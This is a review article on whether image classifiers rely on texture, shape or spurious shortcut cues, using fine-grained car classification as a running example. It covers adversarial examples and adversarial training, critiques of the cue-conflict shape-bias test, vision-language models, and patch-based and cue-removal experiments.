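# Texture shortcuts and semantic cues in fine-grained image classifiers, and their bearing on adversarial vulnerability

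## Image classifiers, visual cues and adversarial examples

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "BMW 3 Series sedan". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs without being given the properties of a picture to use. Sometimes they rely on a property that a person would consider irrelevant, such as the grass under a cow, and fail when the cow stands on a beach. Pixel changes too small to notice can also make these networks give a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers disagree about whether reliance on irrelevant properties explains this second weakness. The question is hardest to judge where classes differ only in detail, as car models do.

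### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as three brightness values (red, green and blue) for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers at the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) describe a deep neural network as a very large collection of simple units, joined by connections of varying strength called weights. Each unit combines its inputs, transforms the result and passes it on to the next layer. The last layer has one output per class, and the softmax function turns these outputs into positive scores that add up to one and can be read as probabilities.

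Training sets the weights by reducing a loss function, which measures how far the scores are from the correct label. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The training algorithm computes how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient), adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images. The loss contains no information about why an image belongs to its class.

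This approach became dominant in computer vision after 2012, when the network AlexNet won the annual contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million of these photographs. Its top five guesses did not include the correct class for 16.4% of new images, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner. Wichmann and Geirhos put the figure for the best networks of 2023 below 1%.

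AlexNet was a convolutional network. These networks slide small filters, which are grids of weights a few pixels wide, across the image and record how strongly each spot matches each filter. Because the network applies the same filters everywhere, a headlight produces the same response on the left of the picture as on the right. Pooling steps then merge neighbouring responses, for instance by keeping only the largest, so later layers cover wider regions in less detail. Early filters typically respond to edges and spots of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as a wheel.

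The main alternative to the convolutional network is the vision transformer. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for a 224-pixel image. They turned each patch into a list of numbers and added a learned code for its position. In every layer, self-attention updates each patch with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, so a patch showing a car's headlight can use information from a patch showing its boot even in the first layer. A convolutional network combines information over that distance only gradually, through successive layers. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation (constraints that discourage memorising), the transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. They caught up or pulled ahead only after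 training on 14 to 300 million images. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) reports that transformers work even on single pixels in place of patches, and beat versions with a built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. A preference for local patterns is therefore a design choice that a classifier can do without.

### The cues in a photograph of a car

Suppose a photograph shows a silver BMW 3 Series sedan on a dealer's forecourt, with the dealer's name printed across one corner of the image, and the task is to name the car's model.

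Texture is a repeating surface pattern that stays recognisable in small patches of the image, such as the slats of the grille, the tread of the tyres or the paving under the car. Global shape is the outline and overall layout, here the bonnet, cabin and boot of a sedan. Local shape is the form of parts and edges, such as the contour of a headlight. A rough way to tell them apart is to cut the photograph into small squares and shuffle them. The slats stay recognisable, the outline is lost, and the headlight is recognisable only if the squares are large enough to hold it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same definitions and treats colour as a further cue, independent of layout and texture. Its definition of texture also includes fine surface detail that does not repeat, so the lettering on a badge could count as either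 texture or local shape.

Cues also differ in whether they have anything to do with being a 3 Series. A semantic cue is a visible property that is part of what defines the class. The headlight design is one, but silver paint is not, since BMW sells the same model in many colours. A spurious cue accompanies the class in the training data without being part of it. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) makes the same distinction between "core" attributes, which are always part of the object's definition, and spurious ones, which tend to occur alongside the object. The dealer's name is spurious, but it becomes a useful predictor if that dealer supplied most of the training photographs of the 3 Series.

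*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a more exact definition. A correlation between a feature and the label is spurious, even if it is perfect, when the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, as with water behind seabirds. Others come from how someone collected the data, as with the dealer's name. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to sort photographs by dealer, the printed name would be the semantic cue and any correlation with the headlights would be spurious.

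A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious correlation in the data. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports shortcuts in two classifiers that had excellent test scores. Both were trained for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag in a corner. The first, an older type of classifier based on statistical summaries called Fisher vectors, had learned to rely on the tag. When the researchers pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The second, a deep neural network, barely reacted when they cut the tag out of horse pictures, but it recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that image preparation had added at the borders.

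Test scores do not reveal shortcuts because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) therefore define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new images of the same kind but fails when conditions change. They distinguish it from ordinary overfitting, where the rule fits only the training images, and from the intended solution, which keeps working after the change. In their toy demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. During training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but dropped to chance once the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. They add that a convolutional network could not have learned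 this shortcut, since its filters treat all positions alike.

Applying this definition requires someone to say which solution was intended, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is "in the eye of the beholder". It also requires a change of conditions that exposes the shortcut. If every future photograph of a 3 Series came from the same dealer, relying on the printed name would never cause a failure.

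### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse

Whether a cue is a shortcut or semantic depends on how it relates to the class, not on whether it is texture or shape. All four combinations occur in the forecourt photograph. Much of the literature nevertheless treats texture as the shortcut and shape as the proper cue. This habit goes back to the finding that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet favour texture, which Burgert and colleagues dispute.

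| | Part of what defines the model | Merely accompanies it |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | The pattern of the grille | The paving of the forecourt |
| Shape | The contour of the headlights | The outline of the dealer's building |

Geirhos and colleagues call texture "only one of many attributes that define an object". Standard networks label their example image, a cat with elephant skin, as "elephant". Skin texture is a good clue that an animal is an elephant, but a classifier goes wrong if it uses texture and ignores shape.

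In some fields, texture is the cue that networks should use. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained networks on images of tissue slides, fabrics and ground surfaces, which have no outlined object and where the fine pattern matters. They split each image into components according to how quickly brightness varies across it. The slowest components carry broad shading, and the fastest carry fine detail. Most of the networks' accuracy came from a few slow components. When the researchers deleted these from all images and retrained the networks from scratch, accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. The gain was only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs of everyday things. They attribute the slow components to background, shading and camera effects, so the shortcut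 here relied on shading rather than texture. This use of "shortcut" is slightly wider than that of Geirhos and colleagues, because the reliance also hurt performance on the usual test images.

### When classes differ only in detail

Fine-grained classification means telling apart classes within one category, such as bird species or car models. *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2021) places it between ordinary classification, such as telling a car from a dog, and the identification of individuals, such as recognizing the same car on two cameras. The paper attributes the difficulty to small variation between classes combined with large variation within each class. For example, a BMW 3 Series seen from the front is less similar, pixel by pixel, to a 3 Series seen from behind than to a 5 Series seen from the front. The boundary with ordinary classification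 is not sharp, since ImageNet includes many dog breeds and bird species.

The cues a classifier can use depend on how fine-grained its classes are. An outline that separates cars from dogs is little help in telling two sedans apart. The remaining cues may be a headlight, a grille and a badge, which together cover a small part of the image, while the background, such as a dealer's forecourt, covers a large part. This gives spurious cues more opportunity to influence the classification, though it does not show that networks rely on them. Researchers can test whether they do using collections of labelled car photographs such as Stanford Cars.

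### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and recent work, such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), still credits them with the first empirical observation of the phenomenon. They took an image that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet label assorted photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in a standard image file. They also altered photographs of cars so that a car detector no longer recognised them, although the cars looked the same.

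Random noise has a much weaker effect. When noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, 51% were still classified correctly, while tailored changes about one sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Digits altered to fool one model also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models. Some altered digits even fooled networks trained on entirely separate images.

The definition in common use today fixes the size of the change and looks for the most harmful one. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker solves

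max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and δ the change, with one entry δᵢ for each brightness value. The limit ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. At ε = 8/255, every brightness value may move up or down by at most eight of the 255 steps. If the resulting image x + δ gets a wrong label, it is an adversarial example. The budget is a crude substitute for "looks the same to a person": sliding the whole photograph sideways by one pixel can break it at every sharp edge, and nobody would notice.

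To find a harmful δ, an attacker uses the same gradient calculation as in training, but computes how the loss changes with each pixel value while keeping the weights fixed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Each change is tiny, but the effects of tens of thousands of them add up. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack, takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original.

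PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible δ, so a failed attack does not prove that a classifier is safe. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better, but other kinds of attack might.

Some researchers also speak of natural adversarial examples. These are unaltered photographs that models misclassify with confidence, and no attacker is involved.

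### Adversarial training

The usual defence is to train the network on adversarial examples. At each step, the algorithm alters images to raise the current network's loss, keeps their correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing the weights that minimise the highest loss the attacker can cause.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training with their one-step attack and cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that when larger perturbations were allowed, networks trained this way adapted to the one-step attack but remained defenceless against PGD. Training against PGD worked better. Their 2017 CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary images and 45.8% of images attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255.

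Adversarial training and its variants remain the most widely used defences, according to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026). The basic procedure has changed little. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, uses large convolutional and transformer networks trained with three PGD steps per image, and reports their accuracy under attacks of 100 steps. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled results for 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models, which on average classify 73.1% of unaltered images correctly, and 46.7% under a standard set of attacks at 4/255. The best ordinary model reaches 91.0% on unaltered images, but some of that gap reflects differences in design and training data. Compared with ordinary models of the same or the closest available design, the adversarially trained models lose 8.5 percentage points on average, which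 is a fairer estimate of how much the defence reduces accuracy.

### Two open questions

Do networks that tell car models apart use headlights and grilles, or things that merely appear alongside each model in the training photographs? If they do use such shortcuts, is that why an invisible change to a photograph can make a network mistake one car model for another?

Geirhos and colleagues thought it plausible that adversarial examples are "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning, because attacks alter patterns that people cannot see but that predict the class well. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier offered an explanation that does not involve shortcuts, in which many small changes to the input add up to a large change in the output.

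A network can, at least in principle, have one of the two weaknesses without the other. One network might identify the 3 Series by its headlights, as intended, but measure them in a way that small pixel changes can upset. Another might rely entirely on the dealer's name in the corner of the photograph. It would be useless on any other dealer's photographs, but it might be harder to attack, because bold lettering is hard to erase when each pixel can change by at most eight brightness steps.

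## Tests that set shape against texture

A network that labels a photograph "cat" may have used the cat's outline or its fur. One way to find out which is to remove one of the cues. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) began by filling objects with solid black and reducing photographs to edge drawings. People recognised these pictures well, but networks did much worse, especially on the edge drawings. The networks had only ever seen photographs, so they may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar rather than because they ignore shape. The researchers therefore built images that look more like photographs and combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Most claims that image classifiers favour texture go back to this cue-conflict test.

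### Building the images

The test starts with two sets of photographs in 16 everyday categories, such as cat, elephant, car, clock and bottle. One set has 160 pictures of single objects on a white background, ten per category. The other has 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures are close-ups of skin or fur. A bottle has no surface pattern of its own, so the researchers used pictures of many bottles side by side, which together look like a pattern. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

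An algorithm called style transfer then merges one picture from each set. It passes both through a network trained to recognise objects. From the object picture, it records which filters respond at which position. From the texture picture, it records how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over the whole picture, which discards all information about position. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image, step by step, until the new image's filter responses come close to both records. The cat with elephant skin was made this way, and the skin also spreads over the background because the texture record contains no positions.

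The researchers combine each of the 16 shapes with each of the 16 textures in five images, for a total of 1,280 images. They leave 80 of these out of the score because the shape and texture come from the same category, so the cues do not conflict.

### Collecting and scoring the answers

Ten people saw all 1,280 images in a session of about 47 minutes. Each trial showed a small square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200 milliseconds (300 according to the paper's main text), and then a burst of visual noise. The noise cuts short the later stages of human vision, which the networks lack. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told to click on the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer, so the instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

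The networks saw the same images. They choose among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so the researchers mapped those classes onto the 16 categories, with "tabby cat" counting as "cat", for example. The score, called shape bias, is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of images on which the answer matches the shape, and n_t the number on which it matches the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. A score of 50% means no preference.

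People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among the four convolutional networks, AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Later work usually used ResNet-50, which has 50 layers, as its reference point. Deeper, wider and more compact networks also favoured texture, as did one trained on a different collection of photographs. The same ResNet-50 design scored 81% after training on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, so convolutions do not necessarily lead to low scores.

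Wichmann and Geirhos report that a re-test of 52 networks in 2021 still found a gap between people and networks, although some newer models had moved closer to people. Shape bias in people seems to vary little with age. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) found that it was between about 88% and 97% in both children and adults. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that the balance between shape and texture differs greatly from one object to another, so an average over 16 categories hides a good deal of variation.

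### Same network, different pictures

In a cue-conflict image, the texture covers the whole frame, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, suspected that this imbalance produced much of the result. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and altered only the test images, first painting the area outside the object white and then also shrinking the object.

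Shrinking the object increases shape relative to texture, because texture fills the object's surface while much of its shape lies in its edges. Halving the height and width leaves a quarter of the surface area but half the edge length.

| Test images | Shape bias (%) | Answers matching either cue (% of images) | Answers matching shape (% of images) | Answers matching texture (% of images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
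| Original | 21.4 | 65.8 | 14.1 | 51.7 |
| Landscape around the object | 55.2 | 58.8 | 32.5 | 26.3 |
| White around the object | 66.3 | 66.3 | 44.0 | 22.3 |
| White, object at 50% size | 87.7 | 57.1 | 50.1 | 7.0 |
| White, object at 25% size | 89.1 | 42.7 | 38.0 | 4.7 |

The first two columns of numbers are from Wolff and Wolff, and the last two are calculated from them by multiplication. Removing the outside texture raised the share of images on which the network named the shape from 14% to 44%. Shrinking the object to half size raised it slightly more and nearly eliminated answers that named the texture. Together, the two changes raised the same network's shape bias from about 21% to about 88%.

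The network's score depends on how the image is laid out, so 88% shouldn't be treated as its true score. A small object on white puts texture at a disadvantage, much as a background full of elephant skin does to shape, and no object size is obviously fair to both. The version with a landscape behind the object is perhaps closest to a normal photograph, and there the network's choices were split almost evenly between shape and texture.

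Wolff and Wolff also tried to compare the cues fairly. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on artificial images in which each class had two marks on a black background, such as a blue circle and a plus sign. The ten marks consisted of four colours, three shapes and three textures. They then paired marks from different classes and recorded which class the network predicted. Its preference for a mark rose in proportion to the number of pixels the mark covered, and when they swapped the large marks with the small ones, the preferences reversed. With size taken into account, the network did not favour colour, shape or texture as such. Its preference for a mark was weaker if the mark varied in hue, resembled the mark of another class, or was missing from some of the training images. These results show that a preference for texture need not be built into a convolutional network. They are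 less informative about networks trained on photographs, because nobody knows how to match the size of a texture, such as fur, to that of a shape, such as a cat's outline.

### A test borrowed from child psychology

Psychologists measure shape bias in children differently. They show a child an unfamiliar object, give it an invented name such as "dax", and ask which of two other objects is also a dax. One matches the first object in shape and the other matches it in texture. From around the age of two, children tend to choose the one with the same shape.

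In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) adapted this procedure to networks. They fed each of the three images to a network and took the list of numbers it computes just before its final layer. They counted the candidate whose list was closer to the first object's as the network's choice. This method needs no fixed set of categories and discards no answers.

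On the original cue-conflict images, ResNet-50 chose shape only 2% of the time, an even stronger texture bias than in the original study. When the researchers gradually faded the texture around the object to white, every model chose shape more often. The vision transformers reached 70–80%, but ResNet-50 only just passed 50%. The pattern was much the same with the original scoring method.

In one control, a ResNet-50 with random weights also favoured shape quite strongly, probably because objects of the same shape sat in the same place and overlapped pixel by pixel. When the researchers varied the objects' position and size, the models still chose shape more often than texture, though by varying margins. The preference was weaker with 256 combinations of simple shapes and textures that the networks had not been trained to name, and some models favoured texture when the objects were large.

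Removing the background does not always produce a shape preference. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled the black silhouette of one object with the texture of another and left the surroundings white. The networks still leaned towards texture, though less than before. Wolff and Wolff, like Tartaglini and colleagues, attribute the difference to what is inside the outline. Style transfer keeps the eyes, legs and folds of a cat, whereas a filled silhouette erases them. The filling may also contain recognisable parts of the other object. The result therefore depends on how the image-maker fills the outline as well as on the background.

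### Are the cues what they are supposed to be?

Burgert and colleagues repeat the objection that texture covers the background, and add that style transfer carries over colours and pieces of contour along with the repeating pattern. One of their examples has the shape of a boat and the texture of chairs. That texture contains chair legs and backs, which are local shapes, and a network that answers "chair" may be responding to them. On this reading, the original experiment partly set global shape against local shape, and the networks' answers are as much evidence about local shape as about texture.

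Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found support for this across a range of networks. They compared how well the networks recognised each category's shape in cue-conflict images with how well they recognised it in plain silhouettes and edge drawings. The results for cue-conflict shapes correlated with those for edge drawings but not with those for silhouettes. Shape, as the test measures it, therefore has more to do with edges and parts than with the overall outline. The results for texture also correlated with those for the shape pictures, as one would expect if the textures contained pieces of shape.

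A more basic problem is that many of the cues are hard to recognise. When a keyboard takes on the texture of elephant skin, the keyboard almost disappears. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in sampled images, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. This affects how to read the human score of 95.9%, because people who cannot tell that a pattern comes from clocks are unlikely to answer "clock", whatever their preference. Geirhos and colleagues had selected textures that networks recognise, but this did not ensure that people would recognise them after style transfer.

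The answer buttons may also have made people more likely to choose shape. The 16 icons showed the outlines of objects, so a participant who noticed both a cat's shape and elephant skin could click on an outline of a cat but not on a patch of skin. Tartaglini and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022, and Burgert and colleagues responded to it by using written names in their own experiment.

The icons may have raised the human score, but they probably did not create the preference for shape. Geirhos and colleagues asked a separate group to ignore shape and click on the texture, and even these people showed a substantial shape bias. This suggests that the preference is hard to suppress, but the result is inconclusive because the group used the same icons and may have struggled to recognise the textures. Studies outside this test provide better evidence. Besides the research on children,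 Wichmann and Geirhos describe a study in which people learned to classify new, artificial objects and relied on shape even though texture was the better predictor.

### What the score leaves out

Shape bias measures the direction of a network's preference between shape and texture, but not how well the network can use either cue. Kim and colleagues show this with an example of two networks. The first matches the shape on 8% of the images and the texture on 2%, so its shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%. The second matches the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%, so its shape bias is also 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%. However, the first network recognises neither cue on 90% of the images, while the second always recognises one of them.

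For the same reason, a network's score can rise without any improvement in shape recognition. If a network matches shape on 20% of images and texture on 20%, its score is 50%. If its texture matches then fall to 5%, its score rises to 80%. Something similar happened with the smallest objects in the masking experiment, where the score rose from 87.7% to 89.1% while correct shape answers fell from 50% to 38% of images. Kim and colleagues produced a similar effect by storing the weights of several ResNets at progressively lower precision, down to two bits. The networks became less accurate on ImageNet, while their shape bias on the cue-conflict images increased.

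Limiting the answers to 16 categories causes a further distortion. If a network's top three answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", the test records "cat", since rabbit is not on the list. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of this limit on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the top answer matched the shape on an average of 4% of images and the texture on 21%, so it matched neither on three quarters of them. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% for shape and 30% for texture. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with all classes allowed and 40% with the restricted list, so the restriction made these networks look less biased towards texture.

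A high score might still mean that a network perceives whole shapes. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), using pairs of generated pictures made of the same 16 square patches. For instance, the patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The local patterns are identical, so a network can name both animals only by using the arrangement. It gets credit for a pair only if both answers are right, and guessing succeeds less than 2% of the time.

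Across 86 networks, the correlation between success on these pairs and shape bias was 0.64, so either measure accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on restyled pictures raised shape bias a lot but barely improved anagram performance. Networks with similar ImageNet accuracy could perform very differently on the pairs. A vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs solved 24% of them and had an ImageNet accuracy of 76%, while one of the same size from the SigLIP family, trained on images with captions, solved 78% and had an accuracy of 75%.

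Studies that use the cue-conflict score also differ on whether shape bias goes with higher accuracy, and Kim and colleagues reproduced both results. Among ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training, those with more texture bias tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. But when the networks had different designs and the same kind of training, those with more shape bias were more accurate. The score is therefore a poor guide to which of two networks is better.

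### What survives of the original claim

When a picture combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, ordinary networks trained on ImageNet mostly classify it by texture, while people mostly go by shape. Wolff and Wolff repeated the test on the original images and obtained almost the same score for ResNet-50 as the original study had. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026), standard networks also favoured texture on new conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, although guidance from a language model during training shifted them towards shape.

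Some of this difference between people and networks is probably real. The background alone cannot explain it, because people saw the same backgrounds. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating an object from its surroundings, which would be a different weakness from preferring texture. The size of the difference is much less certain than it appears from the figures of 96% and 22%, given the icons and the textures that people could not identify.

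A network's score can move from 21% to 88% when someone repaints the background and shrinks the object. The score therefore depends on the pictures as well as the network, and these networks do not bring a fixed preference for texture to every photograph. Burgert and colleagues also point out that a network might follow the more conspicuous cue when two cues disagree, yet depend mainly on the other in ordinary photographs, where they agree.

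The cue-conflict test is of little use for car models because it was built for categories that look very different, such as cats and clocks. Painting the shape of a BMW 3 Series with the texture of a 5 Series would hardly create a conflict, since both are mostly paint, glass and rubber. Burgert and colleagues raise the same objection for flowers. A cue-conflict score also cannot identify a shortcut, because the car's grille and the paving in the background both count as texture.

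### Vision-language models

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a large language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original cue-conflict images to about twenty such models. They asked "Which option best describes the image?" and listed the 16 categories. Shape bias ranged from 47.9% for GPT-4V, which declined to answer about a tenth of the questions, to 73.8% for a version of InstructBLIP. The average was around 62%, and it was slightly higher when the models described the image freely. Most of the models therefore favoured shape, unlike ResNet-50, but none came near the human score.

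Here too, a model can have a higher shape bias than another but name the shape less often. InstructBLIP had the highest shape bias, but its answer matched the shape or the texture on only 72% of the images, so it named the shape on about 53%. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a lower shape bias of 68.3% but named the shape on about 61%.

Many of the models used an encoder from CLIP, a system trained to match images with captions. The most common CLIP encoder among them has a shape bias of about 60% on its own. The shape bias of several complete models differed from that of their encoders by between −9.5 and +7.4 percentage points, so the language model also influences the choice between shape and texture. The three models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect put almost all their confidence in one answer, and in LLaVA-NeXT 7B the top two answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7%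 of cases. The encoder passes on information about both cues, but the language model seems to discard one of them.

Prompt wording had a moderate effect on shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues moved it as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little change in accuracy, by asking about texture or shape or by having another language model search for effective phrasings. They compare this with the original study, in which people's shape bias fell from 96% to roughly 70% when they were told to ignore shape.

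A model can also favour shape over texture without being good at recognising shapes. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models recognised both shapes and textures far less well than people. The models did worst on abstract shapes that do not belong to any familiar object, which people recognised almost perfectly. A model may therefore pick "cat" over "elephant" because it knows what cats look like, without being able to compare shapes in general.

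In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, from the Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 families, on a wider range of conflicts. They used seven kinds of mixed image and collected ten human answers for each image. None of these images directly tests shape against texture. The closest kind combines the coarse light and dark areas of one photograph with the fine detail of another, but it is an imperfect substitute because fine detail includes a shape's sharp edges as well as its surface pattern. People chose the coarse image 79.5% of the time. Four models that the researchers report in detail chose it between 42% and 60% of the time, so they gave more weight to fine detail than people did.

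Asking those four models to attend to the coarse image raised the figures to only 57–68%. In another conflict, which placed the name of one object over a picture of another, a similar request made all four follow the text more than 98% of the time. Gavrikov and colleagues then examined what the encoder passes to the language model. Several of the cues on which prompting had little effect were only faintly present in that signal, which limits what any instruction can achieve.

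## Tests that remove or isolate one cue

A network might recognise a BMW 3 Series from a close-up of its headlight, but also from its grille when the headlight is hidden. The headlight is then sufficient but not necessary. Replacing it with a headlight from a 5 Series would test the network's preference, which is whether its answer follows the headlight or the rest of the car. The cue-conflict test measures only preference. To test whether a cue is sufficient, researchers show a network that cue and little else. To test whether it is necessary, they weaken it and leave the rest of the photograph as intact as they can. Much of the disagreement about texture comes from mistaking a result about one of these properties for a result about another.

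### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot use an object's overall shape. They replaced most of the 3×3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters, which, unlike 3×3 filters, don't enlarge the area of the image that each successive layer draws on. Each unit in the last convolutional layer is therefore computed from a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version.

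For every such square, the network computes a score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It then averages the scores over all squares and applies softmax, so a square's position in the picture does not affect the result. The networks are called BagNets after the "bag of words", a method that classifies a document by counting its words and ignoring their order.

| Network | Width of square (pixels) | Share of image area (%) | ImageNet accuracy, top answer (%) |
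|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 0.2 | 46.4 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 0.6 | 58.7 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 2.2 | 64.2 |
| AlexNet | no such limit | – | 56.5 |
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | – | 76.1 |

The accuracies come from Kim and colleagues, who included BagNets in their comparison. Small patches are enough to classify most ImageNet images. Brendel and Bethge report accuracies of 80.5% with 17-pixel squares and 87.6% with 33-pixel squares when the correct label only has to be among the top five answers. Earlier bag-of-features methods, which did not use deep networks, reached 75% at best.

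Because the scores are added together, it is easy to see which squares contributed most to an answer. BagNets identify flamingos by their beaks, book jackets by the lettering on the cover, and grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck. They often identify the tench, a fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, a spurious cue that arises because people like to be photographed holding up their catch. Few of these cues are repeating patterns, and some, such as beaks and fingers, are shapes small enough to fit into a square.

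BagNets can use only small patches, so their success does not prove that ordinary networks work the same way. Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with ordinary networks and found the closest similarities in VGG-16, an older convolutional network. They scrambled photographs with an algorithm that preserves summaries of a network's filter responses but discards the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. Because the algorithm works from filter responses, it may preserve more of what a network uses than of what people use. It also fails on ResNets, for reasons that nobody fully understood at the time.

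The researchers also blanked out separate squares of a photograph, singly and then together. In a BagNet, the separate effects sum exactly to the combined effect, so five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for "bicycle" than a whole bicycle. In VGG-16, the sum was also close to the combined effect when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks combined distant parts of the image more. They were also less affected when the researchers covered the 100 small squares that mattered most to BagNet-33. The average probability for the leading class dropped to 0.19 in VGG-16, 0.29 in ResNet-50 and 0.39 in ResNet-152. ResNet-50 is therefore a less convincing example than VGG-16 of a network that ignores layout.

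### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues tested need. They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, and altered each photograph in four ways:

- To weaken global shape, they cut it into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, each about 75 pixels wide.
- To weaken local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
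- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but leaves strong edges mostly sharp.
- To remove colour, they converted it to greyscale.

Twenty people saw the photographs for 200 milliseconds each and chose from 16 written category names or a "not clear" button. Each person saw only one version of a given photograph. The networks classified the same images, and a network's answer counted as correct only if the right category received more than half of the probability. The result is retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

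| Retained accuracy (%) | Without colour | Texture weakened | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 92.4 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.8 | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent convolutional network) | 96.9 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 |
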